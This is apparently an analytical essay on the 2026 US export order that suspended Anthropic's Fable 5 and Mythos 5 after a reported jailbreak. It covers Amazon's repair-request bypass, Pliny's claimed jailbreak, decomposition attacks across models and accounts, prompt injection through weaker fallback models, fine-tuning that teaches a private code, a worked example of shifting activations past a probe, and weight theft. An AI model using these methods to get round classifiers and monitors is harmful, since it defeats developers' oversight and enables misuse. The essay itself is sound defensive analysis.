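Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about every company's most advanced models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

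The two sides also describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the call cited a national security threat but gave no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with senior officials and argued that a specific bypass did not carry the same risk as one that removed all the safeguards. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

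The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

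The Fable jailbreak alone does not explain why the order also covered Mythos, because Mythos users have some filters lifted on purpose. Suspicions about who was using Mythos would explain its inclusion better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). If the suspicion was right, Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users failed, and better filters on Fable would not have prevented that.

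The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for AI systems that people use over the internet.

### What Amazon had found

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, has given the most detailed public account of Amazon's report. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

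According to Moussouris in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several more manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

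A script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit it. This helps explain why people described the same finding so differently. Moussouris saw it as defenders' daily work. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates a flaw. Anthropic counted one case in which Fable had done so.

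Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because a model that repairs code has to be able to find what is wrong with it. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, she thought the technique was easy but Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Her claim about the value to defenders is more convincing than her claim that there was no bypass. Fable refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked for it differently, so its filters failed to enforce the rule behind the refusal. Anthropic called the result "a borderline case" for the safeguards. Many of her colleagues agreed with her on the separate question of whether the rule was worth enforcing.

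Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had spoken with technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the report when they signed. The letter shows how much defenders valued the ability, but it is only weak evidence about what Amazon found.

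Officials feared a much larger bypass. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, called Fable "Mythos with guardrails" and wrote that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities.

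That would have been a universal jailbreak, or close to one, but the public evidence does not support that claim. Moussouris describes known and planted flaws, and Axios reported only that the five other companies had called officials, not that they had found anything themselves. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says the capabilities in Amazon's report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The NSA may have known more, but officials told reporters its conclusion without giving the evidence.

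### Sacks's charge that Anthropic refused a fix

On 13 June Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He called this at odds with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first maintained that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. Sources close to Anthropic told Axios and Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

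Much of this disagreement could come from Sacks treating a request to withdraw Fable and a request to repair its safeguards as one. Amodei clearly declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily on Friday afternoon, since the government then made him do it. But none of the accounts describes him rejecting a specific repair. Retraining and testing a classifier takes much longer than the 90 minutes he was given, so in practice he could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the model.

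The blogger thezvi asked what a fix would have meant. Anthropic could block one technique within days, even if it thought the technique harmless. If officials wanted a guarantee that nobody would find another jailbreak of the same kind, no developer could give it. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that it could not promise this, and officials had known about the launch in advance. According to Axios, a source close to Anthropic said the company notified the government several times and the government did not object.

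Anthropic could still have handled the day better by suspending Fable for a weekend while it learned what the government had seen. That would have been far less disruptive than the 18 days that followed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. That is a good objection to a permanent rule, but not to a short pause while someone checks a specific warning.

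### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Vetted users therefore got the less restricted version back before the public got the filtered one.

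By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make Fable worse for defenders. She was wrong about whether Amazon's technique could be blocked but right about the side effect, because the new classifier also stopped more coding requests that were harmless.

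The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had already seen and trained against, so it does not measure how well the new classifier handles other ways of getting the same help.

The best independent evidence ought to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this judgement, and Poireault also attributed it to the company. Anthropic's announcement did not describe the tests, how long they took or any weaknesses the researchers found.

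One reason to give the statement some weight is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls and could easily have contradicted a false account of its own experts' views. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But approval doesn't show how strong the safeguards are, and companies tend to quote the most flattering line of an assessment.

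If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, that view also weakens the case for the shutdown. By Anthropic's account, the government's own testers praised both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were on the version that the Commerce Department had forced offline.

### The jailbreak claimed by Pliny the Liberator

Amazon's was not the only disputed jailbreak that month. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported, Anthropic gave three reasons for denying that this was a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems:

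- The technique coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which works on nearly all language models. It did not disable the classifiers, which run separately.
- Some of the answers had not come from Fable at all.
- The rest contained only general information that was already public.

Pliny's public screenshots are poor evidence of which model wrote an answer. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some of the answers may have come from Opus after the filters had worked as intended. Only Anthropic can check this in its logs, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content, but such a review would miss an exchange that looked harmless to both the filters and the reviewers.

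Pliny may well have bypassed the model's trained refusals, which are much weaker than the classifiers. That would matter for subjects such as psychological manipulation, which Fable's special filters don't cover. But it would do little to give Pliny the abilities that separate Fable from Mythos, because both versions have the same trained refusals.

Anthropic answered Pliny and Amazon in much the same way, arguing that people could get the same help elsewhere. This is the increment premise, the claim that any help that gets past the safeguards adds little to what other tools offer.

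### When "other models can do it too" is a good defence

Anthropic tested its argument on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many less capable models could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it listed could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but Stamos and CyberScoop reached the same general conclusion.

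The defence works only if attackers can use the other tools without extra effort. If GPT-5.5 also had to be jailbroken, the comparison would show only that two companies' filters had similar gaps. Anthropic says the other models found the flaws without any bypass. An open-weight model is the best comparison, because its developer cannot withdraw it or add a filter later. Blocking Fable's help protects almost nobody if a freely downloadable model gives the same help just as cheaply.

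The other tool must also do the same job. Finding a flaw in a chosen file is easier than finding it among thousands of files, and a model that finds it once in fifty attempts is less useful than one that finds it every time. Amazon's researchers chose the code and knew it contained flaws. Anthropic's comparison is therefore fair for the help Fable gave them, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare at searching a large program for unknown flaws.

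Within those limits, Anthropic's defence holds for what Amazon demonstrated. An attacker with Amazon's technique and the same code would have gained almost nothing over someone using GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The capability gain on the CJS scale is zero, and the finding is CJS-0. If Amazon's examples were the government's only evidence, they did not justify withdrawing the model.

### When the defence fails

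Axios reported that an administration official responded to the comparison with other models by saying that those models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger of a bypass depends on the most that the model behind the filter can do, whereas Anthropic judged the bypass by what had come through it.

The official's standard is too strict, since it would count any leak from Fable as a leak of Mythos, even an answer that a search engine could provide. But it points to a gap in Anthropic's evidence. Because Amazon tried its technique on easy flaws, weaker models would match Fable's answers whether the technique could unlock only easy, routine work or everything Mythos can do. The comparison with weaker models therefore can't show how much the technique could unlock.

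In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 5 got halfway to an exploit almost as often as Mythos 5 did, but completed far fewer exploits. A comparison that stopped at the halfway point would not have shown most of the difference between the models.

The gap matters because of how Amazon's technique worked. Fable's filters treated a request for repair as harmless, and the model found flaws while making the repair. Such a request gives a classifier no indication of how hard the flaws will be to find. The same mistake may therefore have applied to a whole range of requests, including some where Fable would have found flaws that no other model could. Anthropic wrote in July that it did not want malicious actors to have a jailbreak that did this reliably.

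Someone could settle the question by testing the technique on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find or exploit. If it failed on a hundred of them, that would be good evidence that it gives access only to routine work. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the comparisons it described all used the flaws in Amazon's report. The company's other filters might have stopped a more ambitious attempt. That is reasonable to expect, since they also check the model's answers and Anthropic had trained them to recognise exploits, but no published result confirms it.

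Another problem is that as weaker models improve, each old jailbreak looks less serious, as with Log4Shell. Often it is less serious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. But if attackers can already get the same dangerous help from ten models, a leak from an eleventh adds little, and the overall danger can still be high.

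Companies that judge their models against one another's can also raise the danger together. Suppose each new model is 10% better at hacking than the best rival already on sale. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best public model is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as good as the original. Anthropic's comparison included five of its own models, so its earlier releases help make its later leaks look harmless. Comparing against an open-weight model with the same ability avoids this problem, because no company could take that ability back by being more careful.

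The comparison also has to be repeated whenever the model behind the filter changes. A technique that unlocked nothing special in Fable 5 could unlock more in Fable 5.1, which is better at writing exploits. So a CJS-0 rating from June is not reliable for the same technique in September unless someone retests it on harder flaws.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained is no longer forbidden, because Anthropic has let everyone search source code with Fable since September. Anthropic still blocks exploit writing, however, so the exploit demonstration remains forbidden. The availability of weaker models is also a much poorer excuse for a leak of this kind, because they finish exploits far less often than Mythos 5.1 does.

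## Harm assembled from permitted answers and weaker models

When Anthropic compares Fable with weaker models, it assumes that an attacker uses one or the other. An attacker can also use both, getting only what the filters allow from Fable and the rest from a model without filters. This can work even if the filters never make a mistake.

Suppose a company's payroll assistant may give total pay for groups of staff but must never reveal anyone's salary. An employee asks for the total pay of a team of five and gets €300,000. The next day, in a new conversation, the same employee asks about four of the five and gets €240,000. The rules allow both answers, but together they show that the fifth person earns €60,000. The employee can do the subtraction on a pocket calculator, which has no payroll data and no filter.

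In a decomposition attack, someone splits a forbidden task into permitted pieces. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the filter lets through something its rules forbid, and the developer can retrain it on that example. The payroll assistant followed its rules both times, so a more accurate filter would allow the same answers. The company could refuse totals for small groups, but that would inconvenience honest managers. It could also track what each employee has already learned, but that works only if it recognises the same person when they return.

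### Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs, under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce, in a sealed environment, an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. According to Anthropic's September card, the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four of the tasks.

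In one of the 11 attempts, Fable only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that each followed the rules. They never showed Fable the target or the overall aim, and the filters blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of the ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a less capable model. In three of those four, the weaker model built the exploit from general material Fable had provided. In the fourth, against Log4Shell, Fable wrote more of the parts, and the weaker model supplied the part that directed the attack at its target.

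Four exploits in 74 hours is about one every 18 hours. The June bounty produced two task-specific jailbreaks in roughly 1,000 hours, but its rules required the tested model to do the main intellectual work. An exploit finished by a weaker model might not have counted. The bounty's long search without a universal jailbreak is therefore little evidence about this way of using Fable.

Anthropic plays down the four exploits. Each approach worked on only one task and took a lot of manual effort, and the second model always supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own.

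The claim is plausible for these tasks. The flaws were public, and attackers have had exploits for Log4Shell since 2021. In the Firefox test, weaker models fell furthest behind Mythos in finishing an exploit, and here a weaker model did that step. But the claim remains a prediction, because Anthropic's card gives no results for the weaker model working alone.

The test also limits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. The claim holds only when the classifiers fire, and they don't fire on requests that look harmless, so Fable answers those with its full ability.

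### Two models that are safe separately

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, had already measured how much a second model can add. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A leading model can do the hard part without producing anything objectionable, and a weak model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

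In one experiment, the goal was to produce a useful program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers used 100 programming questions, each with three possible flaws, and had GPT-4 judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw. They tested each weak model alone, first with a single prompt and then with the task split into parts that it did in turn. The second test shows whether any gain comes from the stronger model or just from splitting the task.

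| Weak model | Alone, single prompt | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored zero in both conditions because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task among copies of one weak model hardly improved the results and sometimes made them worse. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the stronger model. The researchers found similar effects with hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

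These models are outdated, and the researchers used Claude 3 Opus to write the questions and GPT-4 to grade the answers, instead of human experts. The table still shows why Anthropic's prediction needs a test, since the weak models' own scores did not predict how much they would gain from help. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B scored about the same alone, but help from Claude 3 Opus raised one score by 25 percentage points and the other by only 6.

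The Berkeley task was also well suited to this kind of division, because adding a flaw to a finished program is easier than writing the program. With a new exploit, the hard part is often the harmful part, which Fable's filters screen for. This favours Anthropic, at least until weaker models can do the hard part. By then the combination will be more dangerous, but Fable may contribute less of the danger.

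A version of the Berkeley experiment could test Anthropic's prediction. Testers of similar skill would attempt the same exploits, with the same time limit, under four conditions:

- the weaker model alone, with the task given whole
- the weaker model alone, with the tester splitting the task
- the weaker model with help from an open-weight model
- the weaker model with help from Fable 5.1

If the weaker model did as well alone as with Fable's help, Anthropic would be right. If the open-weight model's help worked as well as Fable's, splitting tasks between models would be a real danger, but withdrawing Fable would not reduce it. Fable would add to that danger only if the weaker model succeeded more often with its help than in any of the other three conditions.

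Four successes are far too few for such a comparison. If Fable raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, testers would need about 32 attempts under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 200 under each condition if the rate rose from 10% to 20%.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that fairly weak models can solve existing test sets, so these can't show what a strong model adds. It recommends tasks on which the weak model does little better than guessing. Software flaws that became public after the weak model's training ended would be much better tests than a well-known flaw like Log4Shell.

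### Measuring what an attacker learns

A tester can count jailbreaks because each forbidden answer either appears or doesn't. When an attacker gathers permitted answers, no single answer marks success, so researchers need to measure what the attacker has learned in total. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, did this with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. They compared the probability that an attacking model gave to the correct answer before and after it questioned a larger, filtered model:

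leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If the probability rises ninefold from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The researchers multiply by the final probability to distinguish these cases.

Researchers compared decomposition with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that rewrites its prompt after each failure. A filter checked every request and answer. An attack usually took about six exchanges.

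| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition extracted more in every pairing, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the filter less often. With Llama on biology questions, the filter raised about one flag per 33 attacks, so a developer who bans accounts after repeated flags would hardly have noticed the attacks.

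Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is much easier than making a weapon, and the experiment's filter was Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf model, rather than a system like Fable's. The experiment is better evidence that counting forbidden answers understates what an attacker can learn than of how much an attacker could learn from Fable.

Glukhov and colleagues also designed a defence that guarantees a limit, set by the developer, on how much forbidden information a user can expect to gain over a fixed number of questions. The system returns blank answers at random, more often when an answer could reveal more in the worst case. They proved that any defence with such a guarantee makes the model less useful, because honest users need much of the same information. An attacker who could open a new account and restart the count would also escape the limit.

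### Linking requests across accounts

Newer defences try to judge related requests together. One difficulty is that each request looks harmless on its own. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes *DecompBench*, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents. The researchers used a language model to split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, then showed the subtasks separately to three filter models to check that they appeared benign.

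A monitor that follows one conversation can detect risk building up over several requests, but an attacker can spread the requests over several conversations or accounts, which the monitor assesses separately. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching a bank of past queries for related ones before classifying a new request. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a system that looks for connections in traffic that the developer cannot trace to particular users. In the paper's own tests, the system did much better than earlier defences, including against attackers who adapted to it.

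Defences that improve on earlier ones may still be inadequate. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested ten ways of deciding which requests to block, using 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities. They allowed each method to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many requests. On kinds of task the defences had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

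An attacker who splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests is hard to stop. Suppose an attacker needs six pieces of code and asks for each from a different account, and 1,000 honest programmers ask for each piece on the same day. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests, the monitor can only refuse at random. If it can refuse at most 1% of requests, the attacker gets all six pieces with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. One retry for each refused piece raises that to more than 99.9%.

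If all six requests came from one account, the monitor would have some evidence of misuse, because few honest programmers would want that exact combination. The Johns Hopkins researchers conclude that a monitor able to group all the requests for one task can stop the attack. If the monitor can't do this, the developer needs another measure, such as reliable identification of users, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over what people do with the answers.

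Anthropic is better placed to detect such an attack than the developer in that experiment, because it has account and payment details and stores most Fable traffic for a time. It might therefore catch a lone attacker with one account, but a group with many accounts is harder to catch. Even if Anthropic linked every request perfectly, it would see only Fable's part of the work. The attacker can run the weaker model on their own computer and first combine the pieces into something harmful there.

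### When the fallback is the weak point

Fable's users also get answers from more than one model, though in this case Anthropic combines them. When outside evaluators tested Fable 5 in June, they had trouble telling which model's answers they were scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer itself. Some evaluators tried to score Fable alone, and others scored it with its refusals and fallbacks. The second approach is more informative about safety because the public uses Fable with its filters and fallback.

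Handing a suspicious request to a weaker model makes sense when the user is the threat, because the user gets less help. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the user is the victim. The model's ability to ignore those instructions protects the user, and an older model may be worse at ignoring them.

Anthropic's September card contains several tests of this. In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests with the fallback on but without its prompt injection detectors.

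| Test of Fable 5.1 | Requests that went to a fallback model | Successes through the fallback | Successes against Fable itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 95% | 9.77% of requests | None in 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | About 64% | All successes, 56.87% of total attempts | None in 2,826 requests |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of existing attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 runs | 4 in 5,471 runs |
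| Computer use, Shade attacker | 10% | 1 | 1 |

In both coding tests, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The figures for the stronger attacker imply that nearly nine in ten requests that reached Opus 4.8 ended in a successful attack. Outside coding, the fallback made little difference. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that people already submitted in competitions, and both models resisted almost all of them.

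The zeros for Fable are too consistent to be luck, but they don't prove that Fable would have resisted the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity filter determined which requests each model answered, and it may have left Fable with the easier ones. Anthropic could find out by running the same attacks without the filter on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable. Gray Swan can't do this under Anthropic's current rules, which require outside testers to keep the blocking classifiers on.

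Shade also had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Gray Swan had trained the earlier version on the same 40 scenarios against older Claude models, and Anthropic calls the stronger version's conditions highly permissive. However, real attackers have had longer to practise on older models too, and falling back to an older model keeps that practice useful. Attackers can also influence which model reads the text they plant, because that text can affect whether the filter fires.

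Anthropic's main remedy is a set of probes that check what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. With these probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, the lowest rate of any Claude model in the test. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also ran its automated behavioural audit on Fable with all filters and fallbacks active. In this audit, other models put the tested model into difficult situations and score what it does. Conversations blocked for cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8, and those blocked for biology went to Opus 5. Anthropic found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, which it attributed to the less well-behaved substitute. It added that the substitute is also less able to help with anything harmful.

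Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is reasonable when a criminal is asking for an exploit. It works poorly for a programmer whose agent has just read a file containing malicious instructions, because the weaker model can still follow them and forward private messages or delete data. Refusing outright would avoid this, but it would interrupt legitimate work whenever the filter flagged a harmless request.

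Anthropic could instead choose a fallback that resists injection better. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, which has its own fallback. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was much lower, at 19.47% with extended reasoning on. With the probes enabled, it was 15.76%, slightly higher than Fable's. Before making Sonnet 5 the fallback, Anthropic would also have to check that it gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

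## Routes that avoid the layer

All the attacks so far went through Fable's layer, even those that used only permitted answers. The argument for release also assumes that the public has no other way to use the model's capabilities. That assumption fails if an attacker can retrain a copy of the model, steal the weights, get into an account with fewer filters, or train another model on Fable's answers.

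### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads example requests with the answers they want, chooses settings such as the number of passes through the examples, and gets a private copy with altered weights. The copy stays on the developer's servers. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), developers run classifiers over the examples before training and reject sets that contain too much harmful material.

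This check can't catch everything, because training can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes this finding to Qi and colleagues (2023). A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the refusals without meaning to.

Deliberate attacks do more damage. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes attacks that went through moderated fine-tuning services, used data and computing efficiently, and came close to the maximum harmfulness score on models from several developers. It concludes that refusals in models that customers can fine-tune are "illusory and can be easily removed". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the experiments covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

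With an open-weight model, nobody checks the training examples, and an attacker doesn't need many. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures what such models can do without their safeguards. Its training set for removing the safeguards contains 51 harmful requests, each with a full answer.

Fine-tuning Fable would not switch off its classifier, which is a separate model with its own weights. Even if a customer could fine-tune Fable until it never refused, the classifier would still check each request and answer and block any exploit it detected. The customer would have removed only the trained refusals, which Anthropic already treats as too weak to stop serious hacking.

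Fine-tuning could still make the classifier less effective by teaching the model a private code. The survey lists training on disguised or encoded material as one kind of attack on these services. Glukhov and colleagues proved that no filter on answers can guarantee safety, but their proof assumed that the model could use any code the user knew. An attacker who can train the model needs to teach it only one code that the classifier can't decode.

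The probe has a different weakness, which is that fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. Suppose a probe uses two activations, with coefficients of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A request for malware produces activations of 1.0 and 0.5, so the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probe flags the request. Fine-tuning shifts the activations for the same request to 0.6 and 0.9. The score falls to 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the probe doesn't pass the request to the classifier.

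A developer could avoid this by retraining the probe for every customer's copy, or by sending all traffic from fine-tuned copies to the classifier. Either would cost more than using one probe for everybody. Anthropic may not face the problem with Fable. It offered the model at launch through its API and subscription plans, and did not mention fine-tuning in the announcement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all let outsiders fine-tune some of their models, but a developer can offer fine-tuning for its older models and withhold it for its strongest.

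### Stolen or published weights

A thief who copies Fable's weights gets Mythos, because the probe, the classifier and the logs all stay on Anthropic's servers. The thief can then fine-tune away any remaining refusals. Anthropic could retrain Fable's classifier in June because every user reached the model through its servers, but it can't update a stolen copy or cut off the thief's access. Publishing the weights would give everyone the same freedom at once, and the International AI Safety Report points out that nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

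The argument for releasing Fable therefore depends on ordinary computer security. In May 2025 Anthropic described its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures to keep non-state attackers from stealing weights. For example, two people have to approve sensitive actions, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems.

The limit on outgoing data works because the file containing the model's weights is so large. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to CyberScoop. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief who could send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm would need about 32 days to copy the file. The defenders would have that long to notice the theft, provided that the limit covered every route out.

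ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through new combinations of unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can reliably stop such attackers. The company lists ten security controls but has redacted its caveats about six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls to trust.

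Wide release could make theft of the model's weights somewhat more likely. A product for everyone needs more computers than one for a few hundred organisations, and Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers at cloud providers whose security varies. It also expects theft to become more attractive as stricter identity checks and better defences against distillation close off other routes. Good filters on Fable would also make theft more attractive. That added incentive isn't a reason to keep the model restricted, though, because attackers with no access would have at least as much reason to steal it.

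### Leaks from restricted access

Someone who wants to use Claude Mythos Preview without filters may find it easier to take over a login than to steal terabytes of data. In April 2026 an unauthorised group was using the model, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor.

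The August risk report describes what was probably the same breach. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, most of which passed before Anthropic found out. Anthropic then cut off the access within 90 minutes and said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

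The breach happened when Anthropic was offering the model only to vetted organisations. It is therefore also evidence against restricted release, since restricting a model doesn't guarantee that only the chosen users get it. In June, a China-linked group was suspected of having used Mythos. Officials never backed this suspicion with public evidence, but if it were true, it would support the same conclusion.

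A larger failure involved no attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had no biology classifiers blocking any of the traffic from the companies that supply human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people took part, and only those companies had vetted them. The total was 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so those exchanges never went through the usual review.

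Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, with Claude Sonnet 5 as a classifier. Excluding deliberate red teaming, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. It also argued that a person would need weeks of repeated help to get much closer to a biological weapon. This makes serious harm unlikely, but the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised in the transcripts that remained. The episode raises more concern about monitoring than about misuse, because Anthropic's argument for release relies on finding gaps quickly and this one lasted eleven months.

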